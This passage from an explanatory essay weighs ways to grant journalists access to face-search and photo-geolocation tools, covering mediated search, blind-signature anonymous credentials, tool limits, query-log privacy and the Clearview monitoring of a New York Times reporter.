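If the service returns eight candidates, the mediator doesn't show the reporter the seven or eight innocent lookalikes. If she only wants to check a name she already has, the mediator can answer yes, no or unclear. It can also leave out home addresses.

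The supplier sees the photograph but not which reporter sent it. The mediator sees everything, including what rival newsrooms are working on, so a hacker or a court order could expose dozens of investigations at once. Several governments have helped fund OCCRP's research desk, and a reporter investigating one of them may not want to file a request there.

Getting access to a supplier may be the hardest part. Clearview's settlement bars it from serving most private customers in the United States, and a non-profit mediator that runs searches on behalf of journalists is still a private customer. The mediator could subscribe to PimEyes instead, but it would then rely on a collection that European regulators consider unlawful.

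### Credentials that don't reveal a name

The International Fact-Checking Network says it gives certified organisations a digital badge, which they keep by passing further reviews. A supplier could check such a badge in seconds, but the badge identifies its holder. An anonymous credential would prove only that a recognised body had accredited the user.

One way to admit independent investigators is with a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s. The investigator goes through vetting under her real name. Her phone then creates a random number, called a token, and disguises it. The vetting body signs the disguised number without seeing the token, and the phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the token.

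A toy example shows why this works. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The vetting body has a secret key of 7 and a public key of 3, which anyone can use to check its signatures.

1. The phone picks the token 9 and the disguise 2. It calculates 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves 6, and sends the 6.
2. The vetting body signs it by calculating 6⁷, which leaves 30.
3. The phone divides 30 by 2 and gets 15, the signature on the token.
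4. The supplier receives 9 and 15. It calculates 15³, which leaves 9, so the signature is valid.

The vetting body has seen only 6 and 30, and the supplier has seen only 9 and 15. Even if they compare records, they can't tell which investigator used the token. Real systems add steps to prevent forgery and use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret key.

Each token allows one search, and the supplier keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can reuse one. The vetting body might issue 30 tokens a month to each investigator. This limits the harm if an investigator sells them, although a single search may be enough for a stalker.

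Withdrawing access is harder than with an ordinary account, because the vetting body can't recognise the tokens it has signed. It can refuse to issue more and change its keys every month so that old tokens expire, but an investigator who loses her accreditation on the second of the month could still search with tokens she already has until the month ends. More complex credentials let a user prove with each search that her credential isn't on a list of cancelled ones, without revealing which one it is.

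Unlinkable tokens hide which approved user ran a search, which protects abusers as well as reporters. Suppose an approved user searches for his ex-wife 40 times. If he has an ordinary account, the supplier can see that one person ran all 40 searches and suspend him. If he uses unlinkable tokens, the supplier may notice 40 searches for the same face, but it can't tell whether they came from one stalker or from several newsrooms covering the same story. If the woman complains, the supplier can't identify who searched for her.

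One compromise would give each user a pseudonym that changes every month. The supplier could then spot repeated searches and block the pseudonym without learning the user's name. The credential could also contain the user's encrypted identity, which the vetting body and an independent judge could decrypt only by acting together. But a reporter would have to trust them not to decrypt it just because a government is angry about a story.

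Anonymity also depends on how many people share the credential. If only four accredited investigators work in a country, a search for one of its generals probably came from one of them. An investigator's internet address or card payment could also identify her, even if the credential does not.

Web companies already use similar tokens to distinguish people from bots, but no vetting body appears to issue them to investigators.

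### Limits on the tool itself

If a tool can't return anything very dangerous, its supplier has less need to know who is using it. Norway's public tax lists work partly like this. Residents can look up one another's income, wealth and tax, but Skatteetaten's *Search the tax lists* explains that they can view only 500 people a month. The tax agency discloses a postal area but no street address, and leaves out children and people with secret addresses. Users must log in but don't have to explain their interest.

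A photo geolocation tool could similarly give only the region, as GeoSpy's free version was supposed to, but that would be too vague to establish which building a shell hit.

The limit has to account for how many people live in an area. A circle with a 25-kilometre radius covers about 1,960 square kilometres, which would hold nearly a million people at 500 per square kilometre but only about 3,900 at two per square kilometre. Among 3,900 people, a stalker who knows a woman's age and job may find her easily. The tool should also return a fixed area instead of a circle centred on its answer, because the centre would reveal the location.

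A face search supplier can limit which photographs its tool searches, as the Los Angeles site does by searching only police headshots. A supplier could also limit searches to a named event, for example by collecting only published photographs of soldiers from the units that were in a town when civilians died there. A human rights organisation or a court would be a better choice than the supplier to decide which events qualify.

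Such a small collection would also keep false matches rare, but it wouldn't include a killer from another unit. One reason investigators need a wider search is that they often don't know which unit was responsible.

### How query logs can expose investigations

The access systems that detect abuse best also keep the most revealing records. A log shows whom a journalist is investigating, often months before she publishes. If she uploads a photo of a source to verify his identity, the log also contains his face.

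In one documented case, a supplier monitored searches for a journalist's face. In 2019 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times was investigating Clearview and asked police officers to search for her face. In a recorded account in The New York Times' *The End of Privacy as We Know It?* (2020), one officer said he got no results, although many photographs of her were online. Within ten minutes, he said, Clearview called to ask why he was uploading a picture of a New York Times reporter. The company then deactivated his account.

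Hill told the same story in a talk at UVA Law and in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, adding that Clearview had set an alert for her face and temporarily blocked results for it. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, blamed the missing results on a software bug. When Hill asked whether the company had blocked her, he said he didn't know about it.

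All these accounts come through Hill, so they don't independently confirm one another. But the officer described the call first-hand, other officers told Hill they had received similar ones, and a bug can't explain a phone call. The evidence that Clearview monitored searches for her face is therefore strong. Deliberate blocking is likely but less certain.

Hill was the person in the picture and the police were the users, so no log exposed a journalist's source. The case still shows a risk to journalists who use these tools. A supplier that can set an alert for a reporter's face can also set one for its own investors or for a police chief who buys its product. The supplier would then learn who was searching for these people and could keep them out of the results.

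Courts and prosecutors may want the log too. No public court order appears to have covered a journalist's face search log, but governments have obtained similar records. In 2013 the Associated Press disclosed that the US Justice Department had secretly obtained two months of its journalists' phone records. Many countries protect reporters from having to identify their sources, but a reporter can't invoke that protection if the demand goes to the supplier and nobody tells her.

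### What newsrooms and suppliers can do about logs

A newsroom can keep the detailed log itself, while the supplier records only how many searches the newsroom made. A court would then have to request the log from the newsroom, which can object. Norway does something similar with its tax lists, giving news organisations their own electronic copy so they can look people up without using the public search page. The responsible editor signs Skatteetaten's *Avtale om vilkår for kjøp av opplysninger etter skatteforvaltningsloven § 9-7*, an agreement to use the data only for the organisation's own journalism and not to publish it in searchable form. The Norwegian government has also proposed publishing which media receive the list, so people would know who holds their data but not whom reporters look up.

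Face search companies are unlikely to give a newsroom a copy of billions of faces, so the supplier would still have to process each picture. The newsroom would have to trust the supplier to delete it. This arrangement also works badly for a freelancer, who would have no one else to check her searches.

Another option is a sealed log. The software encrypts each entry so that the newsroom and an outside auditor can read it only if both use their keys. The supplier keeps a digital fingerprint of each entry, which would expose any later change without revealing anything about the search. If a woman complains that a reporter has stalked her, the auditor can ask to open the relevant entries. A court could order both to unlock the log, so it helps if the auditor is in another country. Sealing the log also prevents the routine automated checks that have caught some police officers.

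Short retention is simpler because deleted records can't be seized, but it also destroys evidence of abuse. The alert in Shively, Kentucky, came about three months after the officer's last search, so a 30-day limit would have erased all the search records by then. A supplier could delete the picture after a few days but keep the time of each search and the investigation's code name for a year. An auditor could then see a burst of searches and ask the editor about it.

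Norway's public tax search page takes the opposite approach and shows people who has looked them up. Searches fell from 16.5 million in 2012 to 1.3 million in 2022, according to The Local's *Norway's tax list here's what public tax information doesn't tell you* (2020). A tax official told Norwegian radio and television that many people now hesitate to look others up out of curiosity because they can't do it anonymously, NewsInEnglish.no reports. This is some of the best evidence that identifying users deters casual snooping, though the figures don't show how many of the searches that stopped would have done harm.

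The same notice would seriously harm a war crimes investigation, because it would give the suspect the reporter's name. The EU's company ownership registers therefore tell owners only the occupation of a journalist who looks them up. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2024) objects that this rule would also have protected Pablo González, a journalist whom Poland accused of spying for Russia and released in a prisoner exchange. This is a fair reason to let an independent auditor see the names, but not to give them to owners, because that would expose every genuine journalist too.

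### How the four designs compare

| | Vetting body | Mediated search | Anonymous credential | Limits on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse prevented | Stops most impostors, but few approved users who turn to misuse | Stops most, since staff read every request | Stops most impostors, but makes misuse hard to trace | Protects most private people, if the limits hold |
| Investigators excluded | Newcomers, and anyone who can't wait | People the mediator distrusts or has no time for | The same people as a vetting body | Nobody by status, but many cases need more detail |
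| Exposure of sources | Supplier can link each search to a user | Mediator sees everything | Supplier sees the picture but no name | Supplier sees the picture, unless matching happens on the user's device |
| Cost | Hundreds of dollars per application | Staff time for every search | Vetting, plus software and support | Low per search, once someone has built the collection |
| In use | For fact-checkers; only proposed for these tools | For company research and deepfakes; only proposed for face search | Only proposed for investigators | For police headshots; only proposed for named events |

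The best starting point for photo geolocation is a tool that gives everyone only a rough location, which is enough for many checks. Vetted users could then apply for exact locations.

Face search of the open web is more dangerous, and mediated search seems the best fit for it. It is the only design in which a second person reviews each request before the search is run, so it could stop a stalker who needs only one search. It also takes the most staff time per search. If each request took a researcher three hours, 1,360 requests would take 4,080 hours, which is more than two people's full-time work for a year, and a second reviewer would add more hours.

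Anonymous credentials make most sense for searches that could endanger the investigator but hardly anyone else, such as looking up officials in a restricted collection. A police officer whose photo is searched may want to know who is looking for him, but the supplier has little need to know.
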